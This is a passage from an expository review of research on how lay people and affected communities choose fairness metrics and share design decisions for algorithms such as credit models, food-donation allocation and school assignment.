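In Team 2, all six members presented their top three metrics, and nobody changed their mind. A vote on a joint list failed because they would accept only unanimous decisions. They reached agreement after the woman who had warned about age and credit history suggested applying conditional statistical parity first and then checking that the model treated individuals within each group fairly. Five members wanted counterfactual fairness for the second step. The sixth wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

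Two people dominated the debate in Team 3, which had one member absent. One argued that the bank should first make sure that age, gender and foreign-worker status had no effect, and then consider features like employment. The other wanted to start with those features. The first speaker won the argument, so the team put counterfactual fairness before conditional statistical parity. It also required the subgroup check to include at least age and gender.

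The unanimity rule helps explain why all three teams combined metrics, since a combination lets everyone keep something. Luo and colleagues also think the teams did so because participants cared about both groups and individuals, and no single metric covered both. Team 1's solution supports this explanation, because a bank needs one test for its whole model and another for an individual customer. But the negotiators could add a metric without saying how much accuracy they would give up for it, or what the bank should do if a model passed one test only by failing the other.

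The teams' negotiated choices differed from what a count of individual preferences would have produced. If the researchers had given three points for each first choice, two for each second and one for each third, consistency would have beaten counterfactual fairness by 23 points to 21. In the negotiations, every team adopted counterfactual fairness and only one kept consistency. A member of Team 1 realised that the team would have to explain to others what a "neighbour" was, which she had not fully considered in her individual session. This is some evidence for negotiation over counting votes, although it comes from only 17 people. Luo and colleagues recommend that future tools show members one another's preferences and reasons, to make entrenched positions like Team 2's less likely.

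### Choosing features, metrics and thresholds

In the EARN study, the researchers had already picked the three features to check. In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues instead let 30 people without AI expertise make all the choices that experts normally make. In sessions of nearly two hours, each person worked with a researcher to choose and rank the features they wanted to check for fairness, pick a metric for each, and set a threshold for each feature-metric pair. The main analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants.

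Together, these participants chose 19 of the 20 features, averaging about six each. Gender and foreign-worker status came up 21 times and age 20 times. The next most common choice was whether the applicant had registered a telephone, with 15. One participant called its use "just nonsense". Twelve people chose the number of dependents and ten chose the purpose of the loan, often because they thought the bank shouldn't judge what people wanted money for. An expert who checked only gender and age would have missed most of this. Still, 18 of the 26 participants put a protected feature (gender, age or foreign-worker status) first.

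The participants produced 128 feature-metric pairs. They used counterfactual fairness 31 times, a custom metric 28 times, equal opportunity 20 times, and conditional statistical parity and consistency 18 times each. Again, nobody used demographic parity. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features, and their reasons suggest they had different kinds of unfairness in mind. Several people chose counterfactual fairness for telephone ownership because they thought it should make no difference. Some preferred to compare people in similar financial positions when the feature was dependents, since dependents may affect savings. Five people chose equalized odds for the foreign worker feature because they wanted equal treatment for applicants with bad credit as well as good credit. Applying one metric to every feature, as experts often do, would lose these distinctions.

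Every custom metric combined existing measures, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness. Ten people made all 28 choices, and two of them made 13. Five of the metrics paired equal opportunity with the "true negative rate", which is the share of applicants with bad credit whom the model refuses. Making that share equal across groups also equalizes the share of bad-credit applicants whom the model approves, because the two add up to 100%. The result is equalized odds, which people could already choose. These choices show that people wanted to apply several tests at once, but they are weak evidence that people had ideas of outcome fairness that experts lacked.

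Participants generally set stricter thresholds than the 10% or 20% deviation that experts commonly allow. Those who chose equalized odds for foreign workers would accept an average deviation of 3.2%, and those who chose counterfactual fairness for age would accept 6%. There were exceptions, including one participant who accepted 40% on every feature they assessed.

### The people left out of the analysis

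Luo and colleagues excluded four of the 30 participants altogether. These four thought a fair bank would base its decision on whether people could afford the loan. They wanted the model to use features such as the credit amount and existing credits, and to disregard gender. One said it was fair for everyone to go through "the same litmus paper". The researchers also dropped part of the data from three others, who wanted the bank to leave certain features out of the model's training.

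The reason for the exclusions is sound, though limited. The study was about the fairness of outcomes, while the four excluded participants were talking about how to build the model, and the tool had no way to record what they wanted. Combining both kinds of answer would have made the counts hard to interpret. For example, credit amount is the only feature that none of the 26 chose. The four did pick features like it, but they meant that the bank should use them, whereas the others picked features that shouldn't put anyone at a disadvantage.

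But the exclusions affect the study's main finding, that lay people assess fairness through a broad set of features, each with its own metric and threshold. Seven of the 30 participants gave at least some answers that did not fit that format, and others may have adapted their views to fit the tool. The finding therefore applies to people who accepted measuring fairness by outcomes. When the team next built a tool that could also record views about procedure, it collected many more such views.

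### Writing new criteria

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo and colleagues asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before showing them any metrics. A researcher then explained the eight standard metrics with illustrated cards. Participants next turned their ideas into criteria a computer could check, either by using a prototype or by describing or sketching the criteria for the researcher. The sessions lasted about 95 minutes each and produced 47 criteria in total.

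| Type of criterion | Number of criteria | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| An existing outcome metric, applied to a chosen feature | 15 | 8 |
| A combination of existing outcome metrics | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| A procedural rule about the use of features | 18 | 12 |

Many participants wrote criteria of more than one type, and eight of the 18 participants covered both outcomes and procedure. Even those who used existing metrics mostly applied them to features the law doesn't protect. One woman, for example, used equal opportunity to compare unskilled workers with everyone else. Participants also defined groups themselves. Experts usually treat people under 25 as the protected group in these data, but one man added those over 65.

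The same man wrote a new outcome metric for foreign workers. If $D=1$ means that the model predicts good credit, $Y=0$ that the applicant has bad credit, $T$ is the length of the loan in months and $F=1$ marks a foreign worker, it is

$$P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}0,\ T \le 24,\ F{=}1) = P(D{=}1 \mid Y{=}0,\ T \le 24,\ F{=}0)$$

The metric requires that, among applicants with bad credit who want a short loan, foreign workers get a favourable prediction as often as others do. Suppose the model approves 12 of the 40 foreign workers in this group and 40 of the 100 other applicants. The rates are 30% and 40%, so the model fails for anyone who accepts only gaps of less than 10 points. This metric is predictive equality with an extra condition. It might appeal to someone who thinks banks give locals the benefit of the doubt on small risks.

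Three of the six new outcome metrics measured the share of applicants with good credit whom the model wrongly refuses, without comparing groups. Participants came up with this metric themselves, as it was not on any of the cards. It captures a complaint that any good customer could make, but a bank could get a perfect score by approving everyone.

The procedural rules look quite different. In one, $w$ stands for the weight that the model gives to a feature:

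$$w_{\text{history}} \ne 0,\quad w_{\text{savings}} \ne 0,\quad w_{\text{gender}} = 0,\quad w_{\text{age}} = 0,\quad w_{\text{history}} > w_f \text{ for every other feature } f$$

An applicant who knows no statistics could demand that a bank's model use credit history and savings, give no weight to gender or age, and give credit history the most weight.

Such a rule is harder to score. The prototype calculated the percentage of a participant's procedural rules that the model followed. If the example counts as five rules, a model that gave some weight to age but followed the other four would score 80%. A person with a threshold of 25% would then see the model rated "fair" even though it did what they had forbidden. With more rules, each one would count for even less. The size of a weight also depends on the unit. If a bank records loan lengths in years instead of months, their weight becomes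 12 times as large without changing any decision. An engineer would have to put the features on a common scale before ranking them.

### Why banning a feature is not enough

Ten of the 18 procedural rules banned certain features from the model. Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair as long as it doesn't use protected features. It is easy to understand and check, and it addresses the complaint of someone who thinks a bank shouldn't consider her gender. Its weakness is that other features can act as proxies, carrying much of the same information.

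If a model ignores an applicant's group $G$ and uses only other features $X$, the approval rate in group $g$ is

$$P(D{=}1 \mid G{=}g) = \sum_x P(D{=}1 \mid X{=}x)\,P(X{=}x \mid G{=}g)$$

Banning $G$ ensures that people with the same $X$ have the same chance of approval, but it doesn't change how $X$ is distributed in each group. In the earlier loan example, applicants with the same credit history already had the same chance of approval in both groups, so banning $G$ would not have changed any decisions. The bank would still have approved 56 applicants in group A and only 38 in group B, where fewer people had a long history.

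The simplified test of counterfactual fairness also misses the proxy. If a model doesn't use gender, changing the gender on an application doesn't change the prediction, so the model scores 100%. The metric that people chose most often in *I think this is fair* and the most common kind of procedural rule in the later study therefore test almost the same thing. Conditional statistical parity doesn't catch the proxy either if credit history is the legitimate feature. This bank would therefore pass the combination of these two metrics that all three EARN teams agreed on.

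Some participants may have been willing to accept the 18-point gap between the groups. But only one of the 18 people in the EARN study is on record as raising the problem, so it is unclear how many of the others had considered it. A ban on collecting gender data can also make unfair treatment harder to detect. One participant in the study of self-made criteria asked why the bank needed to collect people's gender at all, then added that it might want the data for "statistical reasons". She was right, because a bank that doesn't know its applicants' gender can't easily measure how its model treats women.

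Luo and colleagues note that this resembles fairness through unawareness and that people also banned unprotected features that might introduce bias. These bans remove some proxies, but a bank that removed all of them might also have to give up credit history and savings. The researchers also suggest tools that let people adjust the links between features on a causal graph. Combining procedural rules with outcome metrics, as eight participants did, is a more immediate safeguard, provided that at least one metric compares the groups without setting the proxy aside.

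### Whether any model could meet the demands

A bank could meet almost all of these demands by approving everybody. Approval rates would be equal in every group, similar people would get the same decision, and changing someone's gender would not change the decision. Of the eight metrics, only the outcome test could fail, because the groups may repay at different rates. The important question is therefore whether a model can meet people's demands and still tell good risks from bad ones.

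One woman in the study of self-made criteria required both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender. Suppose groups A and B in the loan example are men and women. The bank passes the simplified counterfactual test but misses demographic parity by 18 points. If it closes the gap by treating women's applications differently, it will fail the counterfactual test. It can pass both tests by ignoring credit history and everything else that differs between men and women, but then it will make more bad loans and refuse more good customers. An engineer would need to know how many more of these errors the study participant would accept.

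People rarely raised the trade-off with accuracy themselves. In the EARN study, only one participant mentioned it when explaining his thresholds, and his were among the loosest. The wording of the question may have encouraged strictness. *I think this is fair* asked for "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept", which makes any number above zero sound like a concession. Asking how many good customers a bank should turn away to close a gap might have produced different answers.

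Another problem is that the groups are small. Only 15 women in the test data had been in their jobs for more than four years, so changing one decision would move their approval rate by almost 7 percentage points. Even with all 145 men and 55 women, a model that approved both at the same rate in the long run would show a gap of more than 5 points over a third of the time by chance. Someone who checked six features like this with a 5-point threshold would pass such a model only about 6% of the time, by a rough calculation that treats the checks as independent. A large bank has enough applicants to reduce this noise, but may still have few people in a narrow subgroup.

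Because Luo and colleagues expected metrics to conflict, they told participants that satisfying every metric at once was impractical and asked them to reconsider their priorities. Ten of the 26 made changes. An engineer could use the ranked priorities to decide which demand to give up first. Alternatively, the engineer could weight each metric, or show people a curve of the best available compromises and let them choose a point on it. The researchers also consider using only the most popular pairs and thresholds, but warn that this might reproduce widespread prejudices.

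The study of self-made criteria suggests that people may be more flexible than their thresholds imply. Of the 13 participants who set priorities, eight specified how many of their criteria had to pass. Only two of them insisted on all their criteria. Five of them required only their most important criteria, partly because they recognised practical limits. But none of the three studies trained a model to meet the participants' criteria, so the researchers don't know which demands would have conflicted in practice or how people would have reacted.

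### The researcher's part in what people write

Someone with no training in AI is unlikely to write a conditional probability without help. In the study of self-made criteria, a researcher explained the standard metrics before participants wrote their criteria, and almost half the criteria used those metrics. The prototype also could not express a ban on a feature or a measure of overall accuracy, so the researchers had to program those criteria, 13 of the 47, by hand.

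A rule's meaning can change when someone writes it as a formula. The paper describes the rule about foreign workers as covering loans of up to a year, but the formula covers loans of up to 24 months. This may be only a slip in the text, but a bank that followed the formula would check different loans from those described. A participant who can't read the formula has to trust the person who wrote it.

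The tools probably influenced participants' responses as well. The EARN participants had three features to choose from and argued about metrics. Participants who could select any of 20 features selected about six each. When a tool offered rules about how the model uses its features, those rules became the most common type of criterion. The studies involved different people and tasks, so they can't show how much of the difference was due to the tool.

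Luo and colleagues reply that they supported people's thinking without directing it. Participants stated their own ideas first, could ignore the prototype, and confirmed each criterion that a researcher had helped to structure. Feedback from pilot sessions suggested that explaining the standard metrics helped people understand the task without influencing what they wrote. Afterwards, participants averaged 89 out of 100 on a multiple-choice test about fairness. Users of the FairAware dashboard scored far lower on a test of how it worked, but because the tests were different, the comparison is weak evidence on whether personal explanation helps.

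These precautions make researchers less likely to put words in participants' mouths. They don't rule out subtler influence, since participants may approve a neat formula that captures only part of what they meant. Researchers could check for this by having two facilitators work separately with the same person and comparing the criteria, or by showing participants several decisions that follow from their formula and asking whether they still agree with it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that individual sessions with a researcher are too slow and expensive for large numbers of people, so they want online tools that people can use without help. The designers of such a tool would still influence the results through its menus, examples and default settings, and users would have no researcher to tell when an option didn't fit what they meant.

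## The case for sharing decisions rather than collecting preferences

By the time someone writes her own fairness criterion for a bank's lending model, the bank has already decided to automate the decision, chosen what to predict and picked the records to train the model on. The approaches described so far leave those choices with the developer, even when they give people a lot of say over the fairness metric. Advocates of participatory design want the people affected to share in those choices, with enough power to change the result or stop the project.

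### Unions, planners and the ladder

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions and researchers worked together on the computers that employers were bringing into factories and offices. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, trace it to a fear that automation would replace workers or take the skill out of their jobs. The researchers wanted computers to be tools that skilled workers controlled, and they didn't expect good design to settle conflicts between workers and managers. One strand taught workers about new technology so that their unions could negotiate over it, according to Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*

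American companies adopted the method in the 1970s and 1980s for a different purpose, involving office workers in design to get better products at lower cost. The workers who helped did not necessarily benefit. Strong unions backed the Scandinavian projects. These unions could bargain with employers, and their officials answered to their members, but loan applicants have no comparable organisation to represent them.

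In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing in a journal for American city planners, ranked forms of citizen participation on an eight-rung "ladder" by how much power they give people. The examples below apply the ladder to a bank.

| Rung | Arnstein's category | What a bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A borrowers' cooperative owns the model and hires the engineers |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | An applicants' panel has the final say on which data the model uses |
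| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The bank and the panel must agree before the model changes |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two applicants join a committee on which the bank can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The bank surveys applicants, then decides for itself |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The bank publishes a list of the model's features |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The bank runs a course to help refused applicants accept its decisions |
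| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | The bank picks a friendly panel and advertises its approval |

Most of the studies in the previous sections would count as consultation at best. Even the EARN teams negotiated only with one another, never with a bank. Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) offers a more detailed test based on four questions: why a project involves people, who takes part, in what form, and what is "on the table". For each question, a project may consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. A bank could hold long, open debates with applicants but limit the discussion to the wording of its refusal letters.

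Delgado's team applied this test to 80 papers on participatory AI projects and found that all of them gave people a say in the user interface. Only eight let people help shape the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. The last figure partly reflects how the team chose the papers. Each had to describe the design of an AI system, so a community that had rejected one would rarely appear. But interviews with 12 of the papers' authors suggest a similar pattern, since their organisations would often discuss how to deploy AI but not whether to do so. Delgado and colleagues want researchers who call a project participatory to be clear about how much power it gives people, though they don't claim that every project should hand over ownership.

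### Participation washing

Consultation can also leave people worse off if a company uses it to claim their approval. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this danger "participation-washing". Their example is cities that require public workshops before approving a building project. The workshops can become a performance in which experts hear residents' views and then ignore them.

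Sloane and colleagues also point out that millions of people already contribute work to machine learning. They label images, solve the picture puzzles that websites use to detect bots, and produce traffic data by carrying a phone. Many are unpaid and never agreed to help. The researchers want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay people who accept. They contrast both this work and brief consultations with "participation as justice", a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. They doubt that a company selling a product for profit can achieve such a partnership.

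Birhane and colleagues find a much older case in the British Empire, which in the 1920s governed colonies through local chiefs and used their involvement to claim legitimacy. They also describe projects in which participants had real control. In the Masakhane community, more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 languages. But their control over the project didn't extend to what others did with its results, so a company could use them to build a profitable product and give nothing back.

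### When none of the options is acceptable

A sincere consultation can fail too, if it offers only options that people don't want. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, studied how San Francisco assigned children to public schools. From 2011, families ranked as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, and a matching algorithm, which did not use machine learning, satisfied their rankings as far as places allowed. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

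Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and identified three assumptions behind the rankings. One was that families had settled preferences, but parents put their lists together from school tours, scattered web pages and conversations with other parents. White, well-off parents reported that their friends all favoured the same few schools.

The system also treated a ranking as a full account of what a family needed. Parents without a car couldn't use a distant school if no bus went there. A council of African American parents wanted good schools in their own neighbourhoods, which no ranking of the existing schools could express. Finally, contrary to the assumption behind the system's design, satisfying individual families would not have produced a good result for the city, because the schools would have remained segregated even if every child had got into their first choice.

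Ranking fairness metrics also gives people no way to object that a bank shouldn't score them at all. Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weight factors such as distance, comment on the algorithm's rules and discuss the goals in public. They also want families to have the kind of simulations officials use. In 2014, one such simulation led San Francisco's officials to reject a rule that would have made access less equal.

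The case also shows a risk in giving parents more power. Advantaged families had resisted the district's attempts to widen access, and they would probably have the most time for public meetings. Robertson and Salehi want participation to take little time, and they want participants to get help with transport and childcare. They accept that collecting preferences can work well where people have roughly equal power, as at a food charity in Pittsburgh.

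### WeBuildAI: an allocation rule made by its users

That charity, 412 Food Rescue, collects surplus food from shops and caterers and sends it to organisations such as food pantries. Employees called dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation, and volunteers deliver it. A dispatcher could handle more than 100 donations on a busy day, and dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save time and spread the food more fairly. But sending more food to poor areas could mean longer drives, and the staff weren't sure how to balance the two.

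In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved make decisions. Three employees, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (one of them a couple) each built a model of their own priorities. None had a programming background.

They began by choosing between pairs of imaginary recipients. The recipients differed on eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. After 40 to 50 choices, the software estimated how much each factor mattered to that person. It assumed that participant $i$ values giving the food to recipient $x$ at

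$$U_i(x) = \beta_i^{\top} x + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ lists the recipient's factors, $\beta_i$ holds the participant's weights, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation that allows for inconsistent answers. Someone who puts a large weight on poverty and a small one on travel time will usually pick a poor, distant recipient over a richer one nearby.

Participants could also write their own rule by giving points for each factor. The researchers then showed them this rule and the model that the software had learned, without saying which was which, and how well each predicted their answers to 50 new questions. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. One man kept his rule although it matched only 76% of his new answers, against 90% for the learned model, because he thought policy should follow principles. An employee wrote a rule that favoured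 poor areas but gave more weight to travel time when she judged individual cases, and she chose the learned model as more practical. How the researchers asked the question therefore affected which standard people expressed.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible recipients. A recipient earns more points the higher a model ranks it, and the software adds up the points. Participants also decided how much each group should count, on average giving the charity's staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, mainly because the staff knew the whole operation. With only three employees taking part, each employee's model had about five times the weight of a recipient organisation's. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recommendations and makes the final choice.

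To test the combined rule, Lee and colleagues applied it to 1,760 donations that the charity had received over five months in 2018.

| | Dispatchers' actual choices | Simulated choices of the combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
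| Gini index (0 is perfect equality, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer journeys. But the simulation may overstate the improvement, because it included some practical obstacles, such as opening hours, but not all the ones dispatchers faced. Choosing recipients at random would have spread food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so the even spread is weak evidence that the participants' priorities mattered. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence. Lee and colleagues didn't test a rule written by engineers or staff alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from sharing the decision. They also had yet to use the rule for real deliveries.

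All the participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. One employee had believed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but learned from their models that many gave other factors as much weight. However, one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors she cared about most. A bank might not want to reveal its staff's priorities in this way, though its customers would have good reason to want to see them.

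The people who ate the food did not build any models, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about the deliveries. Employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests instead. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers chose the eight factors based on earlier interviews, and the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm. Participants had real control over the balance between need and distance, but much less over anything else.

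### The power to refuse

If people are to share the decision about whether to build a system, they must be able to say no. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The speakers then refused to share the recordings with companies, and insisted that any technology made from the data be built by Māori people and directly benefit them. Birhane and colleagues count this kind of refusal as a form of participation.

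The refusal worked because the community held the data. A bank already has its customers' repayment records and can train a model without asking them. People without such leverage usually have to object after the developers have finished. Lee and colleagues mention Boston's software for setting school start times, which was meant to reduce racial disparities. The city dropped it after residents objected. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, regard this as a common weakness in the governance of new technology, which often leaves marginalised communities with little power until after the harm. They look to Detroit's food sovereignty movement for ways to hold developers to account earlier.

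A bank could let a panel of applicants veto a lending model before the bank buys it. The panel would also need evidence on how the bank's loan officers treat applicants, since the officers would make the decisions if the panel rejected the model. A veto is most useful if the panel can attach conditions to its approval, such as a trial period or a ban on using certain data.

### Who gets invited

The fairness of shared decisions depends on who is chosen to share them. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined recruitment in 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers and practitioners. Researchers usually did the recruiting, often through organisations or social media, and tended to choose people who would use a system or who produced its data. The developers of one tool for healthcare workers left out patients, who were harder to involve and would not use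 the tool themselves. Many papers gave too little detail for readers to judge whom the researchers had missed.

Kim and colleagues recommend building lasting relationships with community groups and creating institutions that connect researchers with them. This advice comes mainly from researchers' experience, and they acknowledge that future studies should include the community groups' perspectives.

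Indirectly affected people are even harder to involve. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, study people who influence AI systems without a direct agreement with them. Their examples include the Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. They propose a three-rung ladder in which a person first needs enough information to make a decision, then the freedom to agree or refuse, and finally the ability to shape the outcome. A former borrower may not reach the first rung because nobody has told her that her records train a bank's model.

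Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. The practitioners among them wanted people's consent but struggled to get it for systems that draw on huge numbers of people. All 12 had been involved with AI in the previous two years, so the interviews don't show what people who don't know they are stakeholders would want.

Another problem with relying on volunteers is that, as Birhane and colleagues warn, an invitation never reaches everyone and typically misses the worst-off, who may lack the time or the contacts. Organisers can pick people at random, as some forms of citizens' assembly do, but a random group may include only one or two members of the minority that a system harms most. Participatory designers often seek out such people deliberately, which gives them a stronger voice but makes the group less typical of the public. Either way, the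 participants have no mandate from the people they are supposed to represent, unlike elected union officials.

### Cost and scale

Participation takes time that most organisations don't set aside. The researchers and practitioners whom Delgado's team interviewed blamed management targets, short grants and pressure to publish. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. That may be true if the two hours change something, but critics of participation washing would prefer no consultation to one that only lets a company advertise that it consulted people.

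WeBuildAI offers a partial answer, because a participant's model can vote on thousands of donations without taking more of her time. But building the model was slow, with participants attending four or five individual sessions over the year, and eight of the original group dropped out after the first one or two. The method also relied on eight factors that people could understand, and Lee and colleagues say a system with hundreds of factors would need new techniques.

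The objection that participation does not scale is harder to answer. Sloane and colleagues note that software companies profit by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, while good participation depends on the place. A lending model that suits applicants in one town may offend those in another, and consulting both would cost twice as much. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that no community process can realistically shape how companies train the largest general-purpose models. They focus on the systems that people build on those models for particular workplaces and communities, where local knowledge matters more.

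Meg Young, who researches technology governance, argues that input from affected communities makes AI more valuable because it directs developers to problems people actually have. Masakhane shows that hundreds of volunteers can work together across Africa. But companies that expect to scale cheaply will have to be persuaded or required to pay for participation in each new place.

### Whether elected institutions should decide

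Himmelreich also argues that participation duplicates the work of existing democratic institutions, an objection that would remain even if participation required few resources. Birhane and colleagues favour participation but agree in part, writing that participatory activities organised by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics", especially where the state enforces the law by coercion. A panel of volunteers recruited by a software company should not decide whether courts may use risk scores to jail people. The San Francisco case also partly supports the objection, because the school board ended the assignment system, which parents could not have done through their rankings.

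Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, reply that democracy requires giving people a say in decisions that affect them. They add that AI now influences who gets a loan or a university place. They propose a right to help set a system's goals, its use of data and the risks it may take. This would go well beyond the right to an explanation or to contest a single decision. People would exercise it through bodies such as local AI councils and through public audits. Himmelreich could agree that citizens need influence but still say they should get it through elections.

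A stronger reply is that elected institutions leave many of these choices open. A legislature can forbid sex discrimination in lending, but it is unlikely to decide whether a particular bank should automate small loans or which features its model should use. The bank's managers, whom applicants did not elect, currently make those decisions. An applicants' panel that dealt with those questions and stayed within the law would not duplicate the legislature's work.

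Legislators could also require large lenders to have such a panel, specify how its members are chosen and list the decisions it can block. That would give applicants some of the leverage that Scandinavian workers had through their unions, and that a food charity's volunteers have because it can't deliver anything without them.

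## Do people agree on what is fair, and whose view counts when they do not?

If a bank gave a panel of loan applicants a veto over its lending model, the panel's members would still have to agree on what they wanted from the model. If most people shared one standard of fairness, the bank would hardly need a panel, because experts could survey the public once and build the fairness metric most people preferred into their models.

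*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations in total, and a 2022 version covers 58. Of the 39 studies, 23 took place in the United States. Eleven concerned criminal justice and seven concerned work, mostly hiring. The researchers also meant different things by fairness. Some asked about the distribution of outcomes and others about the features a model uses, its consistency, or whether people can get a decision reversed. This makes many results hard to compare, but several studies tested the same metric, demographic parity, and reached opposite conclusions.

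### The experiment that favoured demographic parity

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the group metric that best matches lay people's judgements of fairness. They recruited 100 people for each of two scenarios through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One scenario was about software that predicts reoffending and the other about software that predicts skin cancer. In hypotheses registered in advance, the researchers expected people to want equal error rates in the first case and equal accuracy in the second.

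Each participant took up to 20 tests. Each test showed ten imaginary people, with their race, gender and true outcome, and two algorithms' predictions about them. The participant had to say which algorithm was more discriminatory.

Suppose three of five black defendants and one of five white defendants go on to reoffend. Algorithm 1 flags two of the black reoffenders, the white reoffender and one white defendant who does not reoffend. Algorithm 2 flags all four reoffenders and wrongly flags one more defendant of each race. Each algorithm makes two mistakes. Someone who wants demographic parity will say Algorithm 2 is more discriminatory, because it flags four black defendants and only two white ones. Someone who wants equal false negative rates will say Algorithm 1 is, because it misses a third of the black reoffenders and none of the white ones.

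The software considered four metrics: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates (the share of flagged people whom the algorithm flagged wrongly). It started by giving each metric a probability of 25%, then updated the probabilities after every answer:

$$P(h \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(h) \prod_t P(\text{answer}_t \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is a metric, and the last term is the probability that a person who follows $h$ would give answer $t$, allowing for some inconsistency. The software chose each new test to distinguish between the metrics that were still plausible. In simulations with randomly chosen tests, reaching a confident answer took at least 600 tests.

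Demographic parity scored above 80% for 80 of the 100 people in the crime scenario and 73 of the 100 in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than four people in either scenario. The result was about the same for men and women, liberals and conservatives, and younger and older people.

These probabilities are relative, so a metric can reach 80% just because the other three fit the answers worse. Srivastava and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 50 people per scenario, leaving out demographic parity and adding two more error-based metrics. About half the participants then matched none of the metrics, so demographic parity had captured something that the error-based metrics missed. Participants may simply have counted the people flagged in each group and ignored what those people went on to do. One participant complained that an algorithm "expected only black females"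 to reoffend, which is a complaint about predictions alone.

### Later studies that found something else

For *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) also recruited on Mechanical Turk, but they showed people the trade-off openly. Each of the 502 participants compared two models for granting bail, shown as bar charts with percentages. One model treated black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another, and the other did the reverse. The researchers tested every pairing of four properties: accuracy, the rate of wrongly denied bail, the share of defendants granted bail, and whether the model used race.

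When white defendants came off worse, only 16% of participants preferred the model that granted bail equally often (demographic parity), while 47% preferred the one that wrongly denied it equally often (equal false positive rates). When black defendants came off worse, neither model had a clear lead. In nine of the 12 versions of the experiment, neither model was significantly preferred, and at least 24% of participants favoured each one.

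Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, used a design much closer to the 2019 one. They asked 837 people in the United States to choose the better of two models for matching job seekers with employers. Each person made 20 choices, each time seeing the race, expertise and actual hiring result of ten applicants. From these choices, they estimated how much weight each person put on four measures of performance and three of fairness, then grouped people with similar weights into five clusters. One cluster, of 22 people, favoured disparate impact, which is demographic parity expressed as a ratio.

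The table compares these results with those of studies described earlier.

| Study | Decision | How researchers got the answer | People | Support for demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Reoffending, skin cancer | Inferred from choices between models | 100 for each | Best match for 80% and 73% |
| Harrison and colleagues | Bail | Direct choice between two models | 502 | 16% against 47%, when white defendants came off worse |
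| Cheng and colleagues | Child maltreatment | Direct questions about three standards | 12 | 26 of 60 answers |
| Telukunta and colleagues | Kidney offers | Inferred from ratings | 83 | Lowest weight of three standards |
| Yokota and Nakao | Job matching | Inferred from choices between models | 837 | One cluster of 22 people |
| Luo and colleagues, *EARN Fairness* | Credit | Direct choice after an explanation | 18 | No first choices |
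| Luo and colleagues, *I think this is fair* | Credit | Direct choice after an explanation | 26 | None of 128 choices |

### Why the results conflict

The results in the table count against one possible explanation, that demographic parity does well when researchers infer people's standards and badly when people choose for themselves. Yokota and Nakao inferred people's preferences and found little support for demographic parity. So did Telukunta and colleagues, whose version of it got a weight of 0.14 for race, against 0.44 and 0.42 for the other two standards. The three weights were closer together for gender and age. Cheng's team asked people directly, and over 40% of the answers favoured demographic parity.

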